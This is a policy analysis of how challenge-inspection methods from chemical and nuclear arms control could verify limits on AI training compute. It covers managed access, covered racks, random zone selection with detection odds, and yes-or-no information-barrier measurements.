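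Some alternative evidence could be strong. Suppose a data centre's host closes one room to inspectors but shows them from outside that its power supply cannot exceed 2.6 megawatts and that it contains no generator. An H100 chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the room could run about 2,000 of them. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

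Whether this settles the question depends on how strictly the agreement limits training. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP per training run, the closed room could not have broken it alone within the past year, and the host would have shown this without letting inspectors in. But in about two weeks the same room could exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To rule out such a run over a whole year, a closed room's power supply could be no more than about 100 kilowatts, less than many offices use. Newer chips do more work per watt, so inspectors would have to assume the most efficient ones the host could own, which lowers the figure further.

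### Exceptions in American law

The United States added exceptions of its own when it put the Convention into domestic law. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The clause, headed "National security exception" in the U.S. Code, requires a denial to be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons, but it does not require the President to offer the inspectors an alternative.

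This power goes further than Part X, where paragraph 41 lets a host protect national security "under managed access" once an inspection is under way. The American clause allows the President to stop the inspection altogether. *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003), a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the Convention has no provision for denying an inspection. It adds that critics feared a denial could put the United States in breach, and that other countries would copy the clause even if no president ever used it. The critics have the stronger argument on the wording, but no challenge inspection has yet tested the clause.

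The Congressional Research Service summarises 28 conditions that the Senate set for ratifying the treaty, and none of them gives the President this power. One forbids sending samples abroad. President Clinton gave an assurance that no sample collected in the United States under the Convention would go to a laboratory outside US territory (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1997), and Congress repeated the rule in the 1998 act. The restriction protects trade and military secrets, but supporters of the Convention objected that it undermines confidence in the results, because inspectors would have to rely on laboratories in the country under suspicion.

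At an AI site, the equivalent of a sample would be a copy of a log, some training data or the model itself. A ban on removing these would be easier to justify than the chemical rule, because a complete copy of a model's parameters gives the recipient the model, whereas a chemical sample reveals only what is in it. But the objection about laboratories still applies, since inspectors who cannot remove the files need a computer on the host's territory that they have reason to trust.

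In another condition, the U.S. Senate (1997) declared that the Convention served American interests only if every member complied strictly, with compliance "measured by performance and not by efforts". Part X, however, sets a standard of effort for a host that withholds access. A foreign government could therefore do everything paragraph 49 requires and still fail the Senate's test, while the 1998 act lets an American president refuse the inspection entirely. A future AI treaty would also need the Senate's approval, and senators would probably again want firm proof that other countries were complying and a way for the United States to refuse inspections.

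Private owners have further protection. Many secret workloads run on computers that belong to contractors, and under the 1998 act the owner of a site can withhold consent to an inspection for any reason or none. The government must then get a criminal search warrant before a challenge inspection. It has to show a judge probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the act, and the warrant must specify the areas, documents, data and computers that the inspectors may examine. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard, particularly if it rests on intelligence that the government will not share. The American analysis argues that a court-imposed limit on access would not breach the treaty, since paragraph 41 allows for constitutional duties, but that defence covers private property and would do little for a data centre that the armed forces own.

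### Managed access in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors borrowed managed access from the chemical negotiators. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors monitored only its declared sites. Gualtieri and colleagues report that an expert group advising the head of the IAEA recommended drawing on Part X, including its managed access provisions, to make nuclear inspections more effective. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors wider access in the states that accept them.

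The protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety and physical security, and information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what it must to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This rule is stronger than the Convention's because it sets a result that the inspection must be able to reach, while paragraph 49 requires only effort.

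The US version of the protocol, in force since 2009, excludes inspector access to activities of direct national security significance and to places and information associated with them. The United States decides which activities qualify, and it can also choose managed access for them. The exclusion makes some sense in the nuclear field, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state and inspectors have no mandate to prove that it has no weapons programme. That reasoning fails for an AI agreement that applies the same training limit to everyone. Excluding military data centres would then exempt the sites where a government could most easily hide a training run.

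A host may insist on doing part of the inspectors' work, as Iran did at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a building there for explosives tests related to nuclear weapons, and had been asking for access since early 2012. In 2015 the two sides agreed on a special arrangement outside the Additional Protocol, which Iran was not applying at the time. Iranian technicians took the swipe samples. The IAEA monitored the process, but Iranian officials said none of its inspectors were present during the sampling.

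Critics, including American opponents of that year's nuclear deal with Iran, said the IAEA was letting a suspect collect the evidence. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, replied that the arrangement was technically sound and consistent with long-established practice, and that the agency could vouch for the samples. He visited the building himself in September 2015. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA also concluded that extensive work at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

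The three years of building work probably did more to undermine the inspection than the question of who took the samples, which drew most of the criticism. Even proper sampling can only recover what is still on the walls. A challenge inspection of a data centre would have the same weakness if the host had already replaced the disks.

Part X allows for arrangements like the one at Parchin, since the two sides may negotiate "the performance of particular activities" by the host. This could be attractive at a classified data centre, because a cleared operator would search the logs or restart a job while inspectors watched, and no foreigner would touch the machines. But inspectors learn less from watching work done on a computer. An inspector or a camera can see whether a technician wipes the right wall, whereas someone who watches an operator type a command sees only text displayed by software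 the host controls. For inspectors to learn much from watching, the command would have to run on equipment they had checked, or its output would have to match records the host could not have altered.

### Clauses for an AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues copies the Convention's right to enter but leaves out most of the bargain that goes with it.

| Question | Convention, Part X | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
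|---|---|---|
| What must the host open? | Access within the perimeter, with the extent negotiated | Access to the suspected site within 24 hours, with no rules on its extent |
| How can it protect secrets? | Seven listed measures, and others | Inspectors take "absolute care"; sensitive declared sites may get lighter physical checks |
| What if it withholds something? | Every reasonable effort to offer alternative means | No rule for challenge inspections; at declared sites, chips that nobody can verify must be off |
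| What happens to unrelated information? | Inspectors may not seek or keep it | Inspectors report only what is pertinent, but the US and China receive the treaty body's information unfiltered |
| Can evidence leave? | Sampling is open to negotiation | Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from sites of monitored training |

An AI agreement first needs a clause that states more fully what the host must open. At a declared site, negotiators could give inspectors full access to the chips, power supply and network of the declared run, and managed access to the rest of the base. A precedent is the Convention's rule for declared weapons laboratories, which, according to the American analysis, implies that inspectors would normally get full access to areas related to chemical weapons. The 1998 act offers a model for drafting the clause, since it requires the agreements for individual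 chemical sites to list the computers, records and data that inspectors may and may not examine.

The right to protect secrets would need a closed list of permitted measures. A host could cover screens and remove papers, but it could not cover a chip's identifier or turn off an agreed meter. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Their draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and leaves the details to the treaty's technical body. They acknowledge that different rules for different sites could look unfair. The draft does not reconcile this flexibility with its requirement that anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. That requirement has no express exception for classified material, and few intelligence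 agencies would agree to it.

An AI agreement could list the acceptable alternative means in advance and specify how much each one proves. A cap on a room's power supply might suffice under a high limit on training but not under a low one. Repeating a sample of the recorded computation might be an acceptable substitute for reading the training code. Such a list would leave less to argue about during the 84 hours, though somebody would have to revise it whenever the chips improved.

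The hardest clause covers a host that has offered everything on the list and still has not answered the inspectors' question. Under the Convention, this ends in a political argument. Firmer wording, based on the Additional Protocol, would allow protective measures only if the inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further for declared data centres. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off.

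The shutdown rule places the burden of secrecy on the host, which can keep its secret if it gives up the computing. It also gives an honest host a strong reason to help develop better verification methods. But it can only prevent future violations, and chips that are off today may have finished a banned run last month. A government is also unlikely to switch off a system that its forces are using in a crisis. A more modest version could apply to new training and leave existing military services running under a power cap.

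The limits on inspectors would need to be written more carefully than they are in the draft. The draft requires inspectors to pass on only pertinent information, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results. The two countries would be each other's most likely targets for espionage. If inspectors at an American site recorded something irrelevant by mistake, it could go straight to Beijing, and a similar mistake at a Chinese site could send information to Washington. The Convention's simpler rule, that inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, would suit AI better if it also required inspectors to delete such material before leaving the site.

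Finally, an AI agreement would have to deal with national laws like the American act of 1998. It could require each government to show, before the treaty takes effect, that the inspectors' access does not depend on a president's consent and that a judge can issue a warrant for a private data centre within the draft's 24-hour deadline. An American court would need probable cause to issue one, and the main evidence may be the records that the inspectors have come to see.

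## Covering equipment and letting inspectors choose rooms at random

Among other protective measures, Part X allows a host to cover equipment and to limit inspectors to a share of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. British officials had tried both methods at secret military sites before negotiators agreed on the treaty. They wanted to know whether they could let inspectors into a nuclear weapons site and convince them that it held no chemical weapons without revealing its secrets. A server hall poses a similar problem, and some of the British solutions would work there, mainly those for hardware.

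### Six practice inspections in Britain

Archie Hamilton, a defence minister, told Parliament in November 1990 that his ministry and the Foreign Office had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). He said Britain had been the first country to do practical work on challenge inspections. The programme started with ammunition stores. In June 1989 William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, presented interim results from those visits and said trials at more sensitive sites would follow (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Five Hundred and Ninth Plenary Meeting*, 1989). In July 1990 the United Kingdom published a 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

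*Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes two of the most sensitive visits, one of them to a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The host team let the inspectors enter 20 percent of the bunkers and choose which ones, rather than argue over every bunker. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the features that inspectors were not allowed to see, and checks on staff going in and out ensured that nobody removed anything.

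Cooper thought the offer had worked. It gave the inspectors the initiative but kept them from learning how much the station could store or what every bunker held. It also gave them a reason to believe that the unopened bunkers contained no chemical weapons, since the host could not have known which ones they would pick. The inspectors had no portable equipment at the time for examining a munition without opening it. Cooper believed that such equipment, which became available later, would have made it simple to show that the weapons' payloads were not chemical.

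The other visit was to a site that designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The host team divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, which did not always follow the walls between rooms, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them to enter. Staff covered many objects inside the chosen zones. The hosts divided some very sensitive zones into sub-zones and again let the inspectors choose a percentage. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the inspectors could not work out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material in it.

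Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, and Britain later co-sponsored the 1991 managed access proposal, so his account is likely to favour the approach. The article also describes no attempt to hide a mock chemical weapon from the inspectors. It is therefore better evidence that the methods protect secrets than that they catch cheating, although simple arithmetic can provide some of the missing evidence about cheating.

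### Why bargaining over every door failed

In the early British trials, hosts conceded access a little at a time. Inspectors became frustrated at having to fight for each step, particularly when they finally got into a building and found it empty. They then grew more suspicious and demanded more access elsewhere.

Their reaction was reasonable, because inspectors who cannot see into a room have to judge it partly by how hard the host tries to keep them out. If the host defends an empty shed as stubbornly as a secret laboratory, inspectors cannot use its refusals to tell the two apart, and they have to treat every room they cannot enter as a possible violation. Letting inspectors choose the rooms prevented most of these arguments.

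Cooper's main advice to hosts was to decide before any inspection what they could not show. For each sensitive missile, aircraft or room, officials and local staff should agree on the smallest part they had to hide for genuine security reasons. The host could start with a more restrictive offer, which might satisfy the inspectors, and loosen it in stages until it reached this "bottom line". Cooper thought that without such a plan, a host would not be relaxed enough to let foreigners choose where to go in its most secret buildings. Cooperation was also in the host's interest, because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and have less time to learn anything else.

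*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a May 2002 workshop in Washington where John Walker of the British Foreign Office shared similar lessons. Walker concluded that no building is so sensitive that the host cannot provide some form of access. Hosts could also be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious if they felt led around. Hosts who did not know an answer did better to find it than to guess.

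Hosts sometimes had good reason to be wary. In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had secret orders to collect intelligence, with a list of things to find out. The host confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer then called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information. According to Tucker's summary, briefings at US military sites were among the worst in any challenge inspection exercise, because the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible.

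Even experienced teams found the negotiations difficult. In May 2002 Britain rehearsed a visit by foreign officials to Burghfield, where it assembles and dismantles nuclear warheads. It based the exercise partly on its simulated chemical inspections. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, several minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. A badly placed cover would not have caused a security breach, because the exercise took place under an agreement that lets Britain and the United States exchange classified nuclear information. Two rival governments testing covers in an AI data centre would not have that protection, so they would benefit from rehearsing separately, or with allies, before admitting each other's inspectors.

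At a military data centre, the host would have to set limits on access hall by hall. In an intelligence hall, it might let inspectors count the chips and read the power meters, but not see where the cables go or what the jobs are called. Engineers who know the hall would need to help set these limits, since a security officer may not realise that a cable label reveals the name of an operation, or that hiding the chips' serial numbers makes the count worthless.

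### What other countries tried

In August 1989, West German inspectors examined only part of an air force ammunition depot that covered about 150 hectares and had around 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. The team of five examined a repair unit, the place where goods came in and out, and two ammunition stores. They ended the inspection after about six hours because they expected to learn nothing more of importance. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concludes that such a visit can dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons with sufficient certainty and without revealing sensitive information.

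Most of that confidence came from indirect signs. The inspectors looked at the medical station, the scrapyard, the workshops, the staff's clothing and how the depot treated liquid waste. They watched for stunted plants and decontamination equipment. They also noted how staff answered rapid questions, although the escort refused to answer those about guards and manpower. People who handle nerve agent need protective clothing and a rescue service, so a depot with neither is unlikely to store much of it.

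These signs have few equivalents at a data centre. Technicians wear the same clothes whether they are running a banned training run or a permitted chatbot, and the power and cooling equipment can be identical. Large collections of training data, or offices full of model developers, might help the inspectors, but a classified site would want to hide both. Two of the West German team's recommendations would transfer more easily. The host would hand over all its operating data, including energy and water use, and would admit inspectors to sensitive areas in cases of reasonable doubt, after covering papers and classified parts and switching off computers.

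France held a trial inspection on 6 and 7 June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that more trials were necessary, according to the chronology printed with Cooper's article. In July 1990 East Germany and Czechoslovakia submitted reports on their own trials, and in February 1991 Britain and Germany submitted a report on two joint practice inspections, as the document list in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* shows.

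More recent trials have dealt with nuclear weapons. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a model inspection that researchers held in March 2023 at a Swiss Armed Forces site near Menzingen. They were testing an approach to disarmament that separates nuclear weapons from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. They based the procedures on New START and an earlier treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.

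Most of the chemical trials used small teams, usually of about ten people according to Tucker, who notes that a large military or industrial site might need many more. The fictional case at the Washington workshop assumed 30. Language was a problem during a mock inspection in Brazil, where some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard.

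### What a covered object can still prove

Inspectors can still assess the size of what is covered. In the nuclear components building, the hosts judged each covered object or area too small to contain anything relevant to the Convention. If the inspectors agree, they can accept the cover without knowing what is under it. A shell filled with nerve agent has a minimum size, so covers that are each too small to hold one cannot hide any, however many covers there are.

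Computing can be divided much more finely. If a hundred covers each hide eight chips, and cables connect the chips, the host has 800 chips that can work on the same training run. Inspectors would therefore have to add up everything the covers might hide and compare the total with the agreed limit.

How much the host can cover depends heavily on the limit on computation. An Nvidia GB200 processor at 40 percent utilisation performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.2 × 10^22 in a year. At that rate, 32 processors would reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would fill less than half a rack, so a single covered cabinet could hide a violation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 3,200 processors, which would fill 44 racks. Under that limit, the host could cover several cabinets of radio or encryption equipment without giving the inspectors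 much reason to worry.

The power supply limits what covered equipment can do, just as it does for a closed room, and inspectors can check the supply without lifting the cover. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005) suggests a similar approach for weapons factories, where meters on individual machines, such as an induction furnace, might show how often and for how long the factory used them.

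A full rack of 72 GB200 processors draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so under the limit of 10^24 FLOP, the total power supplied to covered equipment would have to stay below about 50 kilowatts. Many halls have secret equipment that draws more than that. In those halls, the host would have to uncover some of it or let inspectors choose which cabinets to look into.

### The odds when inspectors choose

Inspectors can also draw conclusions about rooms they never enter, because the host does not know in advance which rooms they will choose. A host that hides something banned in one room risks the inspectors choosing that room. Cooper considered the inspectors' free choice of bunkers at the RAF station to demonstrate that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons. That inference is nearly right for a large stock spread over many bunkers, but the host could have hidden a small stock in one bunker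 and expected the inspectors to miss it.

The exact odds follow from counting the possible choices. Suppose that a building has N zones, that k of them contain something banned, and that inspectors open n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n zones out of N. In C(N − k, n) of those ways, the inspectors miss every offending zone. The chance that they open at least one is therefore

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

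If inspectors open eight of 40 zones, as in the British components building, they have a 20 percent chance of finding a single zone in breach. The chance of finding at least one rises to about 69 percent if five zones are in breach and about 92 percent if ten are. For a single offending zone, the chance always equals the share of zones opened, so inspectors would have to open 38 of the 40 to be 95 percent sure of finding it. If five zones were in breach, opening 18 would be enough to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one.

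The same formula shows how much the West German team relied on indirect signs. If five of the 35 buildings had contained chemical weapons and inspectors had picked two buildings at random, they would have had only a 27 percent chance of opening at least one of the five.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise what they are looking for, that the host cannot predict their choice and that nothing moves after they make it. Experienced inspectors may do better by following a tip, or worse if the host has studied their habits. Choosing some of the zones at random would make inspectors harder to predict.

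A host that draws the zones, as the host did in the British trial, can also lower the inspectors' odds of finding undeclared racks. In a hall of 400 racks, a dishonest host could put 100 undeclared racks into one very large zone and divide the rest among 39 small ones. The inspectors would then have a 20 percent chance of finding any undeclared racks, compared with 92 percent if those racks filled ten of 40 equal zones. An agreement should therefore require zones with equal numbers of racks or let the inspectors draw them.

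Sub-zones weaken the search further. Suppose ten of the 40 zones are in breach, but the evidence in each is confined to one of its ten sub-zones, and inspectors may open only two sub-zones in each zone they choose. Their chance of finding any evidence falls from 92 percent to about 34 percent. Cooper's hosts used sub-zones only in some very sensitive areas, and an AI agreement would need to keep them just as rare.

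Adding harmless space has a similar effect. Participants at the 2002 workshop warned that a host might propose a larger perimeter to "dilute" the area that inspectors had to search. If the number of zones doubles to 80 while inspectors still open eight, their chance of finding one of five offending zones drops from 69 to 42 percent. If they may open 20 percent of the zones instead, they can open 16, and their chance stays close to 69 percent. Part X allows either a fixed number or a percentage, but a percentage would be safer for data centres, provided that inspectors have time to open the extra zones.

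### Counting chips in a partly covered hall

For example, a declared military site might have a hall of 400 racks. The host has reported its AI chips in another building and says this hall contains only ordinary servers, data storage and equipment for processing radio signals. The inspectors suspect that some racks are full of undeclared GB200 processors. They divide the hall into 40 ten-rack zones, each able to hold 720 processors, and draw lots to choose which zones to inspect.

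| Zones full of undeclared chips | Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Chance of discovery, 8 zones opened | Chance of discovery, 16 zones opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 16 days | 4.4 years | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 1,440 | 8 days | 2.2 years | 36% | 65% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 3 days | 11 months | 69% | 94% |
| 10 | 7,200 | 39 hours | 5 months | 92% | 99.8% |

The search works quite well under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A host would need about nine zones of undeclared chips to exceed that limit within six months, and inspectors who opened eight zones would very probably find some of the chips. The search works badly under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a single zone could exceed it in 16 days and the inspectors would miss that zone four times out of five. Repeated visits would help, because racks are expensive and a host would want to keep using them. If the host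 left the racks where they were, five separate draws would raise the chance of finding a single offending zone to 67 percent. Challenge inspections are too rare for this, but an agreement could provide for regular visits to declared sites.

The inspectors would do much better if they drew individual racks instead of zones. Suppose the host has put ten undeclared racks side by side in one zone. If the inspectors draw eight zones, which contain 80 racks, they will find the undeclared ones 20 percent of the time. If they draw 80 single racks from across the hall, they will find at least one about 90 percent of the time. However, they would have to walk through the entire hall to reach those racks, and the British hosts used zones partly to keep inspectors from forming a picture of the whole building. A host might accept the wider draw if it could cover everything along the route.

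Where the host has declared AI chips in a hall, inspectors also need to check their number, because an agreement that limits computing capacity depends on the total. At the RAF station, by contrast, the host wanted to hide how many weapons it had, and the Convention gave the inspectors no reason to ask. At an AI facility, the host would have to list the number of chips in each rack before the draw, and inspectors would compare the racks they opened with that list. If the host declared 28,800 chips in 400 racks, and all 80 of the racks drawn singly contained the declared 72, the inspectors would have counted only 5,760 chips but could still be fairly confident that no more than a few racks differed from the list.

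For such a count to work, the host and inspectors would need to agree on what may disappear under a cover.

| What the host could cover | What inspectors would still need to see |
|---|---|
| Labels that name owners, programmes or operations | The position of every rack, and an identifier for each AI chip in the racks they open |
| Screens and status displays | Power meters for each rack or group of racks |
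| Cable routes and the layout of the network | The number and type of data cables that leave each zone |
| Radio receivers, encryption devices and other non-AI systems | The outer size of each cover and the capacity of the power supply under it |

Hosts and inspectors would probably argue most about the network. Its layout can reveal how an intelligence agency moves data between systems, which is a legitimate secret. But the connections also determine whether thousands of chips can train one model together, so covering them completely would hide some of the best physical evidence of what the hall can do. Inspectors could count the cables at the edge of each zone, without tracing where they go, to get a rough idea of how quickly the zone can exchange data with the rest of the hall.

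Counting chips also takes longer than counting bunkers. In a GB200 rack, the 72 processors sit in 18 trays under metal cooling plates, so an inspector at the front sees only closed trays. To check that the processors are there, somebody has to switch off a tray and pull it out, or read the processors' identifiers electronically, which requires trust in the software that reports them. Inspectors could open one or two trays in each rack, again chosen at random. At half an hour a rack, a single team would need 40 hours for 80 racks, nearly half of the 84 hours the Convention allows.

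Covers could also make equipment overheat, which was not a problem in the bunkers. A working rack gives off a lot of heat, and a cloth over an air-cooled rack could trap it. A host would need screens that let air through, or would have to shut the equipment down. It should prepare and test the screens beforehand, since staff who improvise with plastic sheets may damage the machines or leave a label showing.

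The pause for covering equipment, between the draw and the inspection, would also need rules. At the RAF station, checks at the bunker doors were enough because a weapon could leave only through a door. Guards at a server hall could likewise stop anyone from wheeling out a rack during the pause, but they would not notice if an operator elsewhere on the base changed what the rack was running.

### What an open rack leaves unanswered

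The British inspectors could establish that a bunker held no chemical weapons by going in and looking. If they found a weapon, X-rays or ultrasound could in principle show what it contained. The West German team expected to tell a chemical shell from an explosive one in most cases by using X-rays or by listening for liquid with a stethoscope. By contrast, an inspector who opens a server rack and finds 72 declared AI chips has confirmed the inventory but learned almost nothing about how the chips are used, since the same chips can do permitted or banned work.

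Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and accounting for what known ones do as separate tasks. Letting inspectors choose rooms at random, with equipment covered, can help with the first task, including finding a hidden hall inside a declared base. Of their six layers of verification, interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

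The formula fails when inspectors apply it to computing instead of hardware. Suppose ten of the 40 zones in a declared hall are running a banned training job when the inspectors reach the perimeter. If an operator stops the job before anyone opens a rack, no zones remain in breach, and the inspectors have no chance of catching one even if they open all 40. A host could not make ten bunkers of nerve gas harmless that quickly.

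The chemical weapons inspectorate was not set up to examine computers. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, according to Tucker, and inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. The list of approved equipment excluded digital cameras because electronic images are too easy to manipulate. An AI inspectorate would have the same doubt about whether nearly every file it drew at random had been manipulated, unless the file came from records that the host could no longer alter.

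## Measurements that give only a yes or a no

Chemical inspectors can test a suspect substance directly instead of relying on the host's files. But a full analysis may also reveal a company's secret process or a military laboratory's research on antidotes. Paragraph 48(e) of Part X, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, therefore lets the host restrict the analysis. Inspectors then learn only whether the sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty's three schedules or "appropriate degradation products", the substances left when those chemicals break down.

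Nuclear weapons laboratories have taken the idea further by building machines that measure a secret object and show only a red or green light. A similar machine might one day answer a yes-or-no question about a classified training run, but governments would first have to agree on exactly what the question means.

### Testing a sample without reading all of it

The host's representative normally takes the sample, and inspectors analyse it on the spot if they can. According to the OPCW fact sheet *Sampling and Analysis*, chemists split the sample into eight portions. The host gets one, the inspectors use two, and the other five stay in reserve in case outside laboratories have to analyse the sample. At least two laboratories would then do so.

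The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the compounds in a mixture, which take different times to pass through a long tube. The spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each compound and records the masses of the pieces. Software compares the pattern of masses with a library of known compounds to identify the compound. The instrument can usually detect a compound at about one part per million.

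Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* describes a program called AMDIS with a "blinded" mode that prevents the operator from seeing or recording the raw data. The program compares the sample with the OPCW's library and lists only the matches that reach a set probability. Inspectors and host negotiate how much the screen may show. At the program's strictest security level, it shows how many compounds matched but not which ones, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

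An innocent host that asks for the blinded mode risks a false accusation. The program searches a small library for a reasonable match, so in rare cases it can mistake a harmless compound for a banned one. In open mode, inspectors could rule out the error by comparing the same reading with large commercial libraries, but the host would have to show more of its chemistry.

### Poisons on no list

A restricted search cannot identify a poison that is missing from the library, and Tucker points out that this gives a cheating state a strong reason to develop an unlisted one. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was on none of the schedules (OPCW 2019). Member states then added to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

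Later that year, laboratories found traces of a poison in blood and urine from the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The poison resembled two of the new entries but was unlisted (OPCW, 2020). Navalny survived that poisoning and died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine had killed him, according to *В ЄС оголосили санкції проти шести росіян* by Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service. Epibatidine is a frog toxin that is also not on the schedules.

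None of these discoveries came from a restricted search. Outside laboratories typically work without the blinding software and can apply several techniques to the same sample.

The OPCW has been filling gaps in its library, but inspectors may use some of the new entries only if the host agrees. This condition applies to the fingerprints in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), which cover unlisted substances, including raw materials for the newer nerve agents and two compounds that can form when mustard gas is made or breaks down. OPCW (2026) repeats the condition in its note on the current library. A host that had destroyed its mustard gas could therefore object to a search for some of the traces the gas left behind.

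Tucker, citing the chemical weapons expert Ralf Trapp, explains that blinded software would be inappropriate if the accusation concerned a new type of agent. The inspection team could then insist on open mode and, if the host refused, report that the host had kept it from carrying out its mandate. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because a meter designed for older training methods may not detect a new one.

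### A sealed processor and two lights

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem because the object they want to check is secret. A warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons, and a detailed record of them could reveal its design. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, describes two seemingly contradictory demands: the measurement must release no classified information, yet the inspectors must have confidence in the result.

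An information barrier is meant to satisfy both. In the design that MacArthur (2001) describes, a protective shell surrounds the detectors and computers, and the display and controls outside connect to them only through special data barriers. The best-known example is a Russian-built machine called AVNG, which checks plutonium in a closed container. It works in this order:

1. An operator puts the container in the measuring chamber and closes the door of a room that blocks radio signals.
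2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show the proportions of the different forms, or isotopes, of plutonium.
3. Another counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in bursts, so neutrons that arrive together indicate how much of that isotope is present. Combined with the proportions from the gamma rays, this gives the total mass.
4. A processor inside the shell compares the results with thresholds that both sides have agreed on.
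5. Lights outside show whether the object passes each test.

*Testing the AVNG* lists the three tests: whether plutonium is present, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. An inspector who sees three green lights knows that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, but not whether it holds 3 or 5. The ratio test can also pass plutonium that is slightly below weapon grade. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, defines weapon-grade plutonium as at least 93 percent plutonium-239. An object containing only plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 could pass with 91 percent plutonium-239.

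Tests of this kind check for attributes, which are properties that any weapon of a certain type should have. In the alternative method, the processor compares each object with a template, a reading from a reference weapon. A template can distinguish one weapon design from another, but somebody has to store the secret reading and convince the inspectors that the reference weapon was genuine.

### What the nuclear trials showed

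AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. According to Shea and Rockwood in *Nuclear Disarmament*, the three wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor warheads or their components in nuclear-armed states. The initiative produced a model agreement and ended in 2002. Shea, who led the IAEA's part of the work, blames its end on politics more than physics. He says elections changed the leadership in both countries, and the new governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

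The technical work continued. According to Smith, in *AVNG*, all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the machine, and Russia's VNIIEF weapons laboratory built it. VNIIEF demonstrated it to American and Russian observers at Sarov in June 2009 (*AVNG System Demonstration*). The Americans had already shown the Russians a similar system of their own. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the Russian visitors chose a sample for a second measurement to check that the results were consistent. The hosts also showed that the system shut down if anybody tried to breach the barrier.

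The UK and Norway tested a simpler device in the same month as the Sarov demonstration, during an exercise in which inspectors followed a mock nuclear bomb through several days of dismantling (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The countries swapped roles, so the British, who have nuclear weapons, played the inspectors from a state without them. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Each country had built a prototype from a joint design. The device had a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that deleted its data as soon as it had shown a red or green light.

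The inspectors used the device four times and got a green light every time. They reported high confidence that the declared bomb had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had kept their secrets. But cobalt-60 gives off two strong, well-separated gamma rays, which makes it much easier to identify than plutonium. Neither the device nor the hosts' documents could prove that the object had been a bomb of the declared type. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem" and did not solve it.

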